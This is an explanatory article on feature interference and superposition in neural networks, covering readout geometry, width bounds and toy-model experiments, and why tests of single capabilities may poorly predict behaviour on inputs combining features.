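# Feature interference in neural networks and the difficulty of predicting behaviour from tests of single capabilities

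## Features, directions and what it means for them to overlap

Feature interference occurs when a neural network's internal signal for one property of an input partly mixes with its signals for other properties. It can arise when a network keeps track of more properties than it has independent directions to record them in, so that some of the directions overlap. Researchers study the effect in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. Developers and auditors often test one ability at a time, but if the signals mix, the results may be a poor guide to what the model does when a single input requires several abilities. Researchers disagree about how much mixing occurs in large language models and how much it matters, and the disagreement sharpened in the last months of 2026.

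### The parts of a transformer

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. These numbers are called activations. A list of two numbers defines an arrow in a plane, and a list of 4,000 defines an arrow in a space of 4,000 dimensions, which is impossible to picture but follows the same algebra. This arrow is called the activation vector, and most of what follows is about the angles between such arrows.

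Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token's position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own contribution back, and after the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers make these contributions. Attention heads move information between positions, and each head determines which earlier tokens to read and what to copy from them. MLP layers work on one position at a time and contain neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, defines a neuron as one unit in the intermediate layer of an MLP, whose output is a single number. The neuron multiplies a fixed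 vector by this number, called its activation, and adds the product to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Researchers can therefore study the inputs that make a neuron fire separately from the vector it writes when it does.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own computation, that the network represents, such as a text being in French or an image containing a wheel. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the leading idea about how networks represent features, each feature has its own direction in activation space. If the features have values f₁, f₂, … and directions w₁, w₂, …, the activation vector is roughly f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, with one term for each active feature. The classic example uses word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting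 the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty were separate vectors that one could add or subtract.

The network may need a long and complicated computation to work out whether a text is in French, but the hypothesis only requires it to record the answer linearly. To read a feature back, one takes the inner product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, which measures how far the vector extends along that direction. The inner product is zero when the two are perpendicular (orthogonal) and grows as they line up.

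The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and wrote with the third in mind. On that definition, a feature is roughly a property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. They added that they were not very attached to it. The definition matters because any claim that a network has more features than dimensions depends on how one counts features.

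### Overlap, superposition and interference

A plane has room for two perpendicular directions, and a space of n dimensions has room for n. Any further direction must lean towards or away from some of the others. But the number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network that tolerates a little overlap can represent far more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition. It causes interference, which is the contribution that other active features make to the reading of one feature because their directions overlap with its own.

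Overlap can cause large errors when five features share two dimensions. Suppose their directions are unit vectors spaced evenly, like the spokes of a wheel. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of about 0.31, while directions two places apart are separated by 144 degrees and have an inner product of about −0.81. If the first feature is absent and both its neighbours are active at strength 1, the reading along the first direction is about 0.62, so anyone who counts readings above 0.5 as "present" would wrongly detect the feature. If the first feature is active at strength 1 together with the two features on the far side of the wheel, the reading is about 1 − 1.62, or −0.62, and the feature seems to be absent. In a space of thousands of dimensions, each overlap can be far smaller, but many more features can contribute.

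In both cases the error arises only when two or more features are active together. When one feature is active alone, the reading along its own direction is exact, and the false readings along the other four are at most 0.31, so a threshold of one half removes them. Elhage and colleagues built their account on this fact. Most features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs (few sentences mention any given person), so any two are rarely active together. Networks also contain nonlinear steps that can discard small amounts of noise. One example is the ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Where both conditions hold, the benefit of representing extra features can outweigh the harm from occasional interference. The amount of interference therefore depends on the angle between two directions, on which features are co-active (active on the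 same input), and on what the next layer does with the result.

A stricter definition has since come into use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a set of features as being in superposition if it meets two conditions. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with at least one other feature's direction, and a single decoder (any procedure that takes in the activation vector and returns the feature values) must recover every feature to within a stated error. The second condition excludes networks that mix their features beyond recovery. Having more features than dimensions forces some directions to overlap, but directions can also overlap when there are fewer features, so the definition includes sets smaller than the number of dimensions. Below, "superposition" has its usual meaning of more features than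 dimensions.

### Why a mixed neuron is not proof of superposition

Researchers first came to these questions through polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it was tracking something that cats and cars have in common, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, generated images that excite it as strongly as possible. The images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle shared shape. They also explained that such neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Shone and Dunlap (2026),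 in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, recount how findings of this sort helped push researchers away from neurons and towards learned features and directions.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. Polysemanticity and superposition are different things, though people often confuse them. There are at least three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

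The simplest example of neurons that look polysemantic without overlapping features is a rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, "in French" and "about cooking", and each feature has its own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, French points along (0.71, 0.71) and cooking along (−0.71, 0.71). French text now changes the activation of both neurons, and so does a recipe, so each neuron looks polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, so projecting the activations onto the French direction gives exactly the French value, whatever the cooking value is. Rotating the axes back restores the original arrangement. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that definitions of superposition should refer to feature directions, not neurons.

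A neuron can also respond to more than one feature because this helps the computation, even when the network has ample room to represent each feature separately. For example, a small network can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Its neurons then respond to both x and y.

Some features may not be directions at all. In InceptionV1, scaling one layer's activations up or down changes what later layers respond to, even though the direction of the activation vector stays the same, so the vector's length carries some of the meaning. A neuron in such a nonlinear code can seem to represent a mixture of features when examined alone.

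The remaining possibility is that a network has no set of features to find. Mathematicians have built networks that store facts in the binary digits of their weights and extract them with chains of ReLUs, like a table lookup. These constructions need more numerical precision than real networks have. A milder version is conceivable where a network has memorised a lot of data with little pattern in it. In this version, the network would hold a dense binary code of its input, and every unit would contribute to many unrelated answers.

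Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron counts as "polysemantic" can depend on what one counts as a single concept. To someone who had never studied thermodynamics, a neuron that tracked entropy would appear to respond to two unrelated things, heat and the mixing of gases.

The residual stream can also hold features in superposition even if every MLP neuron responds to only one feature. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues for roughly this picture, with superposition in the stream, where compression is most needed, and none in the neurons, where interference would add too much noise. The number of polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence for or against interference.

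### Where the idea came from

The term "superposition" in its present sense dates from *Zoom In*. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. They expected the next layer to contain another car detector, but the car signal appeared to spread over a number of neurons that mainly detected dogs. They interpreted this as a way for the network to save neurons, since a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together. The problem of co-active features arises when they do.

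One circuit in one image model was thin support for a general principle, so two years later Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, set out to show that superposition happens at all. They trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they chose, so that they could check directly how many features each network represented and at what angles. The networks represented more features than they had dimensions, provided that the features were sparse. This result led to the broader conjecture that an ordinary network is a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The interpretation of the original car circuit is now in dispute. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, one of the people who found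 the circuit, argues that he and his colleagues misread it and that no later neuron reads the supposed combination.

### Two meanings of "probing a capability"

People who speak of probing a model for a capability may mean either of two procedures, and interference affects them differently.

In a capability test, the tester gives the model a set of prompts or tasks, such as questions about computer security, and scores the answers. A linear probe examines the model's activations rather than its behaviour. The researcher collects activation vectors from texts that have some property and texts that lack it, then trains a linear classifier (a weighted sum and a threshold) to tell the two groups apart. Course slides from Stanford (2026) cite the growing success of such classifiers as a reason to think that networks arrange their features linearly.

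Capability tests and internal readings can give conflicting results for the same model. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone "unlearning", a set of methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge, here about cyberattacks. These methods lower a model's score on questions about the subject, but most of those studied appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Such a model would do poorly on a capability test even though an internal reading might still detect the knowledge. The reverse can also happen, because a probe can detect a property that the network never uses to produce its answer.

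In a linear probe, interference enters the measurement itself. Other features add to the weighted sum or subtract from it, and the classifier has no later layer to clean up the result. Shi and colleagues give an extreme case with two features that share a single dimension, one pointing each way. A linear reading can account for no more than half of the variation in either feature, however rarely they occur together, while a simple nonlinear reading recovers both almost perfectly once they are rare. A low probe score is thus compatible with a feature that is present and perfectly usable. A high score has its own limits. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels:

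- some information about the feature is in the activations;
- a stated kind of decoder can read it accurately;
- the researcher has found the network's actual direction for it;
- a reconstruction can replace the original activations without changing the model's behaviour;
- changing the feature changes behaviour by the expected route;
- the account predicts new cases to which nobody fitted it.

A successful probe supports claims near the top of this list, the weakest ones. Predicting behaviour takes the ones near the bottom.

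Interference affects the result of a capability test only if it reaches the network's output. Later layers may filter it out, and training encourages this wherever the interference would cause frequent errors. If some remains, the test can detect it only on the prompts the tester chose, and prompts written to isolate one ability tend to activate a narrow range of features together. A thousand features make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, so testing each feature by itself leaves nearly every combination untested. This would be harmless if the effects of features simply added up, but interference is one reason they might not.

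Interference is only one possible cause of unexpected results on inputs that combine features, so such a result doesn't by itself show interference. A network whose features were all perpendicular would still use its nonlinear steps to compute things from combinations of them. For example, a model that refuses a request in English but grants it in French may have learned to refuse mainly from English examples, with no leakage between directions.

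Concern about unexpected capabilities predates this theory. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper on the mathematics of transformers, which observed that developers and users keep discovering capabilities, including harmful ones, years after a model is trained. Feature overlap can explain some of these surprises only if the directions in real models overlap appreciably, the overlapping features are active together often enough to matter, and the resulting error persists through the later layers and changes what the model does. The question is whether such interference makes behaviour hard to predict from tests of one capability, and if so, by how much.

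## Theory: what a readout picks up when directions overlap

The harm that overlapping directions do depends on how a later layer, or a researcher, reads a feature back from the activation vector. If the activation vector is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … and every direction has length 1, its inner product with feature j's direction is

wⱼ · h = fⱼ + the sum, over all other features i, of fᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

The first term, fⱼ, is the value the readout is meant to recover, and the rest is interference. Interference raises the reading when the overlap is positive and lowers it when the overlap is negative, so contributions from several features can add up or cancel.

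A neuron in the next layer does nearly the same thing. It takes the inner product of h with its input weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. (An attention head compares two activation vectors with each other, so overlaps in both vectors affect the result.) But the neuron's weights need not point along wⱼ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the vector that reads each feature is perpendicular to the other's direction, so both features are read back perfectly. Overlap is therefore harmless in principle if each feature's direction has a component that the others lack. Once features outnumber dimensions, no choice of reading vectors can remove all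 the interference, because m readings computed from fewer than m numbers cannot all vary independently.

### Five features in a plane

The five directions spaced like the spokes of a wheel have overlaps of 0.309 between neighbours and −0.809 between the rest. A readout of these directions can pass every single-feature test and still fail. Elhage and colleagues gave their small networks a readout of the form ReLU(wⱼ · h + b). A bias b of −0.309 is a natural choice for these directions because it exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours.

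| Active features (strength 1) | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active alone, it reads 0.691 and the other four read zero. By symmetry this holds for all five, so testing one feature at a time would reveal no fault. Neighbouring pairs also read correctly. But when features 2 and 5, which lie on either side of feature 1, are active together, each reads 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature 1 is inactive, but features 2 and 5 each add 0.309 to its readout, leaving 0.309 after the bias. The readout therefore reports only feature 1 and misses the two active features. The same kind of error occurs with all five non-neighbouring pairs, out of ten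 possible pairs.

No other bias would fix this. If feature 1 is absent and both its neighbours are on, its readout picks up 0.618, so the bias must subtract at least 0.618 to give a correct zero. But if feature 1 is present along with a feature two places away, only 0.191 of its reading is left, so the bias must subtract less than 0.191. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove a general test for readouts of this kind when every feature is either off or on at strength 1. For k active features, the test adds each feature's k largest positive overlaps to the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative ones. If the directions have length 1, this total must be below 1 for every feature. The pentagon fails the test for pairs because its total is 1.427.

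The readout is only one source of error. Directions 2 and 5 add up to 0.618 times direction 1, so features 2 and 5 together produce the same activation vector as feature 1 at strength 0.618. If strengths can vary, no readout can distinguish these two inputs. A lookup table could identify all sixteen patterns with at most two active features if each feature is either on or off, because every pattern then produces a different vector. Even then, all five directions together sum to zero, so no readout can distinguish an input with all five features on from an empty one. Shi and colleagues make the same point with three directions 120 degrees apart.

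### From five features to a million

In a space of thousands of dimensions, each overlap is far smaller, but many small overlaps can add up to substantial interference. Suppose that features have random directions in d dimensions and that k of them are active at strength 1. The overlap between two random directions averages zero and has variance 1/d. The interference on an absent feature is a sum of k such overlaps, so its standard deviation is √(k/d). Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives this variance and approximates the sum by a normal distribution. In simulations with up to 24 active features and 512 dimensions, the approximation was close to the observed failure rate where failures were rare.

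With a width of 4,096 and a million features, 100 of them active, the standard deviation of the interference is 10/64, or about 0.156. If any readout above 0.5 counts as present, the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, which a normal variable exceeds about 0.07% of the time. About 700 of the roughly one million inactive features would therefore be counted as present. Nearly all of the 100 active features would be identified correctly, but about seven in eight features reported as present would be false positives.

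| Active features | Standard deviation of interference | Absent features read as present | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.11 | about 3 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 | 0.07 on average |
| 200 | 0.22 | about 12,000 | about 2 |

If a million features were each tested alone, every test would pass, because the threshold is 32 standard deviations away when only one feature is active. Tests of pairs would also pass in this model, though there are about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, far too many to try. The largest overlap between any two features is likely to be about 0.11, so two active features could raise the reading of an absent one to 0.22 at most. False readings first become common when around 45 features are active. The pentagon is misleading here because, in a wide layer with random directions, failures come from many features being active at once.

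A real prompt never activates just one feature. A question about chemistry, for example, also has a language, a tone, a grammatical form and a topic. If a typical prompt activates 100 features, interference is already present in ordinary tests, and a tester who could check the readings would soon learn how often errors occur. But which 700 features give false readings depends on which 100 are active, so knowing the errors on one prompt would be little help in identifying the errors on a very different one.

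A carefully chosen combination can cause a false reading with far fewer features than a typical combination needs. For any given absent feature, the eight features that overlap it most have a combined overlap of about 0.56, enough to push its reading past the threshold. There are about 2.5 × 10⁴³ sets of eight, so trial and error would almost certainly not find the right one, but anyone who knew the directions could find it by sorting the features by their overlap with the absent one.

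All these figures assume that the directions are random and independent, that which features are active does not depend on their directions, and that every active feature has strength 1. In general, the variance is the sum of the squared strengths divided by d, so weaker features interfere less. The figures also assume that the readout is a plain inner product with a threshold and that there is no other noise. A trained network probably violates the assumptions about directions, since training can adjust the directions according to which features occur together.

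### What limits the damage

The number of false readings depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total. Doubling the total from one million to two million would double the 700 false readings, whereas doubling the active features from 100 to 200 would multiply them by about 17. Sparsity also makes any particular bad combination rare. If two independent features are each present on one input in 100, they occur together on one in 10,000.

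Nonlinear filtering can weaken or remove true readings as well as false ones. In the pentagon, the bias that cancels a neighbour's overlap also cuts a true reading from 1 to 0.691. Multiplying the output by a constant restores this reading to 1, but a feature active at strength 0.309 or below still reads as zero, even when no other feature is active. In the million-feature example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 would reduce the false readings from about 700 to about one, but would leave about five of the 100 active features undetected.

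A network could also try to spread its directions more evenly, but geometry limits how far this can reduce the total squared overlap. For m directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared overlaps sum to at least m(m − d)/d, counting each pair twice. The pentagon's total of 7.5 equals this minimum. A related result, the Welch bound, is that the largest overlap is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum average squared overlap is only 0.4% below the average for random directions, so more even spacing would barely reduce the total. It could help against unlucky combinations of features, since the Welch bound allows a largest overlap as low as about 0.016, compared with about 0.11 for random directions. The more promising way to reduce interference on ordinary inputs is to put the large overlaps between features that rarely occur together.

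Allowing reading vectors other than the feature directions has limited benefit. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of the pentagon has a total squared error of 3 units, against 7.5 for readings along the features' own directions. But for evenly spread directions like these, the best readout multiplies every reading by the same factor, here 0.4. The readings keep their order, so an absent feature between two active ones still has the highest reading.

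### How much width each kind of readout needs

Garg and colleagues work out how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to read each of m features to within an error ε, whichever k features are active. For a fixed ε, a width of order k² log m is enough. If every overlap between two feature directions is below ε/k, then k overlaps add up to less than ε. Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps of around 1/√d, so getting a typical overlap below ε/k takes a width of order k²/ε². The factor log m allows for the pair with the largest overlap.

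They also prove that no linear map can do much better, even if the reading vectors are chosen freely. If the width is below roughly (k²/log k) × log(m/k), some reading vector overlaps by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates just those k features produces an error larger than ε. The required width therefore grows nearly quadratically with the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

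Adding a bias and a ReLU does not improve this guarantee. If some input without the feature gives a higher inner product than some input with it, no bias can reverse the order, and neither can a ReLU or any other function that never decreases. Filtering this way still helps on the inputs that usually occur.

A readout needs far less width if it doesn't have to work for every combination of active features. Vompa shows that, for any given set of k active features and random directions, a width of order k log m suffices with high probability. Without other noise, the condition is d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 100 active features among a million, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 15,300 dimensions, less than four times the width in the example. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for the ReLU readout. With well-spread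 directions, it can handle a number of active features approaching d/log m on typical inputs, but only about √d if it must be right on every input. In one of their illustrations, with 50 features in 25 dimensions, the readout correctly identifies all six active features. By their theorem, that arrangement is safe for every combination only up to three active features.

This gap matters for testing because a readout can do well on almost any sample of combinations and still fail on some that nobody sampled. Random sampling can be used to estimate how often the readout fails on similar inputs, but it can't rule out failures that a deliberate search could find.

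Sparse optimisation reads all the features together and can read every combination correctly with far less width. The standard method, basis pursuit, finds the feature strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activation vector. A feature that seems present only because it overlaps with others drops out, because the others already account for the vector. With suitable directions, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough for exact recovery. Leaving out constants, this is about 920 for k = 100 and m = 1,000,000, compared with about 138,000 for k² log m.

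A single neuron cannot run such a search, though several layers might approximate one. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative procedures of this kind, but adds that it is unknown how much language models use this ability. If they use it, a researcher who takes plain inner products would measure more interference than actually affects the model's computation.

### Storing features and computing with them

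A network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "a medical question in French" from "medical question" and "in French". Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that this takes much more width than storing features does. In their main task, the network receives on-or-off features, only a few of which are on at once, and must compute whether both features are on in each of m′ listed pairs. Both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition.

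Storing the m′ answers can take as few as about log m′ dimensions, but computing them takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. The proof relies on counting possible tasks. The m′ outputs can come in many different orders, and a network that can be set up for any of them needs about m′ log m′ bits of parameters to specify which one it has. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, n has to grow at least as fast as the square root of m′ log m′. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, which is about two million for 4,096 neurons, ignoring constants. The number of features a layer can store, by contrast, grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the lower limit on neurons.

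The limit applies to a single design that can be set up for any list of pairs, but one fixed list can need much less width. Shi and colleagues describe a construction that makes every pairwise combination of m features readable with about √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of active features is fixed. So the limit does not show that a network is too narrow for the combinations it needs.

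Errors are harder to contain in computation than in storage because each layer's errors enter the next layer's input. Constructions that chain many layers prevent these errors from building up, in one case by adding layers that round the readings back towards clean values. Shi and colleagues also report that two features can each meet a weak standard of linear readability even when no MLP layer can make their combination linearly readable. Testing each feature alone would then not reveal that the network cannot detect them together.

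### Unrelated features and related ones

The meaning of the features affects which errors a tester could expect, although the readout equation does not include it. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. Incidental interference occurs between unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, that share dimensions because they seldom appear together. Structural interference occurs between features whose arrangement reflects a real relationship. For example, a model might place the days of the week in a circle because they follow one another in a cycle.

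They illustrate the structural kind with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. Any two of the hand-game features overlap by −0.5, heads and tails overlap by −1, and the hand-game features do not overlap with the coin features. A feature's group therefore determines which other features can disturb its reading. A method that returned five separate vectors and treated the overlaps as noise would lose this information about how the features relate.

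Incidental overlaps are harder to anticipate. A tester would have no reason to pair marine biology with abstract algebra, and the directions for these topics can overlap with few errors because the two seldom appear together. An error would appear only on a text about both, which a test set is likely to lack.

Structural overlaps are easier to guess but can still cause errors. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they usually occur together. Each then strengthens the reading of the other, which helps on ordinary texts. But if they overlap by 0.6, a text about Christmas in July would give "December" a reading of 0.6 from "Christmas" alone, enough to cross a threshold of one half. A tester who knew that the two were related would at least know to check for this error.

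### Applying the theory to a trained model

Predicting errors in a particular model requires a list of its features, their directions, and a record of which are active together and how strongly. No one has all of this for a large language model, and the predictions are very sensitive to it. In the million-feature example, a researcher who knew only that between 50 and 200 features were active would have to allow for between three and 12,000 false readings.

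Assuming random directions could make the estimate of interference too high or too low. The floor on total overlap counts every pair of features equally, including pairs that never occur together. A network that put its large overlaps between such pairs would meet the floor and still have little interference on real text. A network that lined up related features would have more interference among them than the random estimate, and perhaps less elsewhere. The bounds on width don't show which case applies, because they describe the best possible arrangements or random ones, and training need not produce either.

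Knowing how often a readout gives false readings would not be enough to work out how often the model behaves wrongly, because later layers may filter out the errors. Shi and colleagues note that the overlap bounds concern how well a linear readout recovers feature values at one place in the network, and do not directly limit the model's loss on a task. Vompa likewise describes the link between these results and how language models work as speculative.

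## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

Researchers can measure interference exactly in toy models, which are small networks trained on data with known features. They know how often each feature is active and which features occur together, and they can calculate every overlap between features from the trained weights.

### The 2022 model

Elhage and colleagues gave their networks a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise fell uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into m numbers, h = Wx, and tried to reconstruct it:

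x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The network reconstructs the features using the transpose of W, so each entry of WᵀW is the overlap between two feature directions. Training minimised the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by a chosen importance.

In one experiment, 20 features shared five dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. A version without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest at every sparsity. The ReLU version did the same when most features were active at once. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, at first by pairing less important features and giving the two in each pair opposite directions.

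The case of two features in one dimension shows why a feature goes abruptly from dropped to superposed. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability p. The network can keep one and drop the other, which gives a loss equal to the variance of the dropped feature, p/3 − p²/4. Alternatively, it can point them in opposite directions. There is then no loss when only one is active, because the ReLU sets the other's negative output to zero. When both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values (inputs of 0.9 and 0.6 give outputs of 0.3 and 0), which adds an average loss of p²/3. As p falls below 4/7, sharing gives the lower loss and the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1), even though both losses change smoothly with p. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance and found such jumps.

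They also split the loss by the number of active features. If the average number of active features is well below one, nearly all the loss that depends on the feature directions comes from inputs with a single active feature. Training then rewards handling features one at a time and puts little weight on combinations. A language model processes many features at once, so its training should penalise common combinations that interfere badly much more.

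With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the directions formed small regular shapes: opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms. Different shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape. Elhage and colleagues thought these patterns might be partly specific to the toy model.

Correlations between features changed the arrangement. Features that tended to occur together were perpendicular where there was room and close together where there was not. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, even though the network had more features than dimensions. Inputs drawn from only one set would therefore cause little interference.

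Another network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Computing them exactly takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When features were sparse, the trained network shared neurons among them, sometimes unequally. For example, a neuron might receive feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and send its output to A's result with weight ½ and to B's with weight 2. If A is 1 and B is absent, A's result is correctly 1, but B's is 4 instead of 0. If B is −1 and A is absent, B's result is correctly 1, and A's is only ¼ instead of 0. A second neuron suppressed B's result when A would have raised it, and the final ReLU removed any negative remainder. Such suppression can also weaken a true value of B when both features are active.

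### What later work revised

The abrupt change occurs in individual features but not in a large network as a whole. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model with 10,000 features of equal frequency and importance, 50 of them active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other with almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width increased, the fraction of features represented rose continuously until all were represented. The width needed to represent them all grew roughly in proportion to the number of active features and only logarithmically with the total number.

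Beyond that width, doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the reconstruction error, and doubling the width halves it. Guo and colleagues predicted both effects using the normal approximation for interference, with the average squared overlap set to its geometric minimum. The prediction closely matched the trained networks, so estimates based on random directions are reasonable for many independent features. When features differed in frequency, the network represented the common ones first. A network may therefore fail a test of a rare ability because it dropped the feature rather than because of interference.

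The regular shapes depend on the set-up too. Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a quadratic objective can favour one large block of overlapping features over many small shapes. They also describe networks where random initialisation put several features on one neuron and training left them there, even though the networks had room for every feature.

### When interference helps

Interference behaves like noise in these models largely because the features are independent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the 2022 network but replaced its features with the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions. Each input indicated which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The features were still known exactly, but they were correlated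 as words are in ordinary writing.

Suppose two words always appear together and share one dimension, each with a direction of length 0.71. When both are present, each output receives 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from interference by the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. More generally, Prieto and colleagues show that if a network has no ReLU and its data vary in at most m dimensions, the best weights make the interference on feature i exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is the part of fᵢ missing from the feature's own contribution.

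This arrangement also needs smaller weights. A network that recovers 10,000 words separately and filters out the interference needs a direction of length about 1 for each word, so the squared lengths sum to about 10,000. A network that uses the correlations in 1,000 dimensions needs a total of only 1,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours using the correlations, as does a narrow layer. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clusters in narrow networks. The clusters weakened as the network widened and returned when training included weight decay.

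With 1,000 dimensions, the months of the year formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" lay near the months it occurs with. Given "Christmas" alone, the network reconstructed it at only 0.2 instead of the correct value of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" raised this value, and context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out samples that contained "Christmas". When "December" and similar words appeared without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU prevented a false output for it. The contributions from all twelve months together nearly cancelled out.

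"Beatles" was a more extreme case. The network barely reconstructed the word when it appeared alone, but in real contexts it accounted for more than half of the word's variation, and interference again helped in 81% of samples. A test of "Beatles" by itself would therefore miss that the network represents the word fairly well in articles about the band. The pentagon of five features in a plane has the opposite problem, because each feature reads correctly by itself but some pairs fail. Context can also weaken a word's reading, because the bias that prevents false readings reduces it when the word appears with words it rarely accompanies.

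Overlap of this kind carries information about whether the feature is present. Interference tends to raise the reading for "Christmas" when the word is present, whereas the random-direction estimate assumes that interference is equally likely to raise or lower a reading whether or not the feature is there. A low average overlap is therefore not always best, and removing all interference could make reconstruction worse.

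Helpful interference did not remove the need for filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, a purely linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed the ReLU. These counts depend on a fairly lenient threshold, which was half of each word's variation. Words in meaningful clusters are not necessarily represented accurately, since even words that the network reconstructed poorly lay near related words. Circles can also form without correlations between features. When Prieto and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 113, the numbers were uncorrelated but still formed circles, because the network used their sines and cosines in the calculation.

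### Interference in the weights

Overlap affects the connections between features as well as the readings. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the 2022 network as a simple circuit that copies each feature to its own output. The entries of WᵀW are then virtual weights, the direct effects of one feature on another's output through the matrices in between. The intended circuit has one connection per feature, but the compressed network also connects unrelated features because their directions overlap.

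One experiment used a small network with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs, so about two were active at once. The virtual weights included 100 intended connections and 9,900 unintended ones, called interference weights. Two training runs used different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the sampled data. The intended connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the size of an interference weight in one network did not predict its size in the other. Both runs stopped early to match patterns in a one-layer transformer. With full training, the intended connections agreed perfectly between the two networks, while the interference weights became more structured but still differed.

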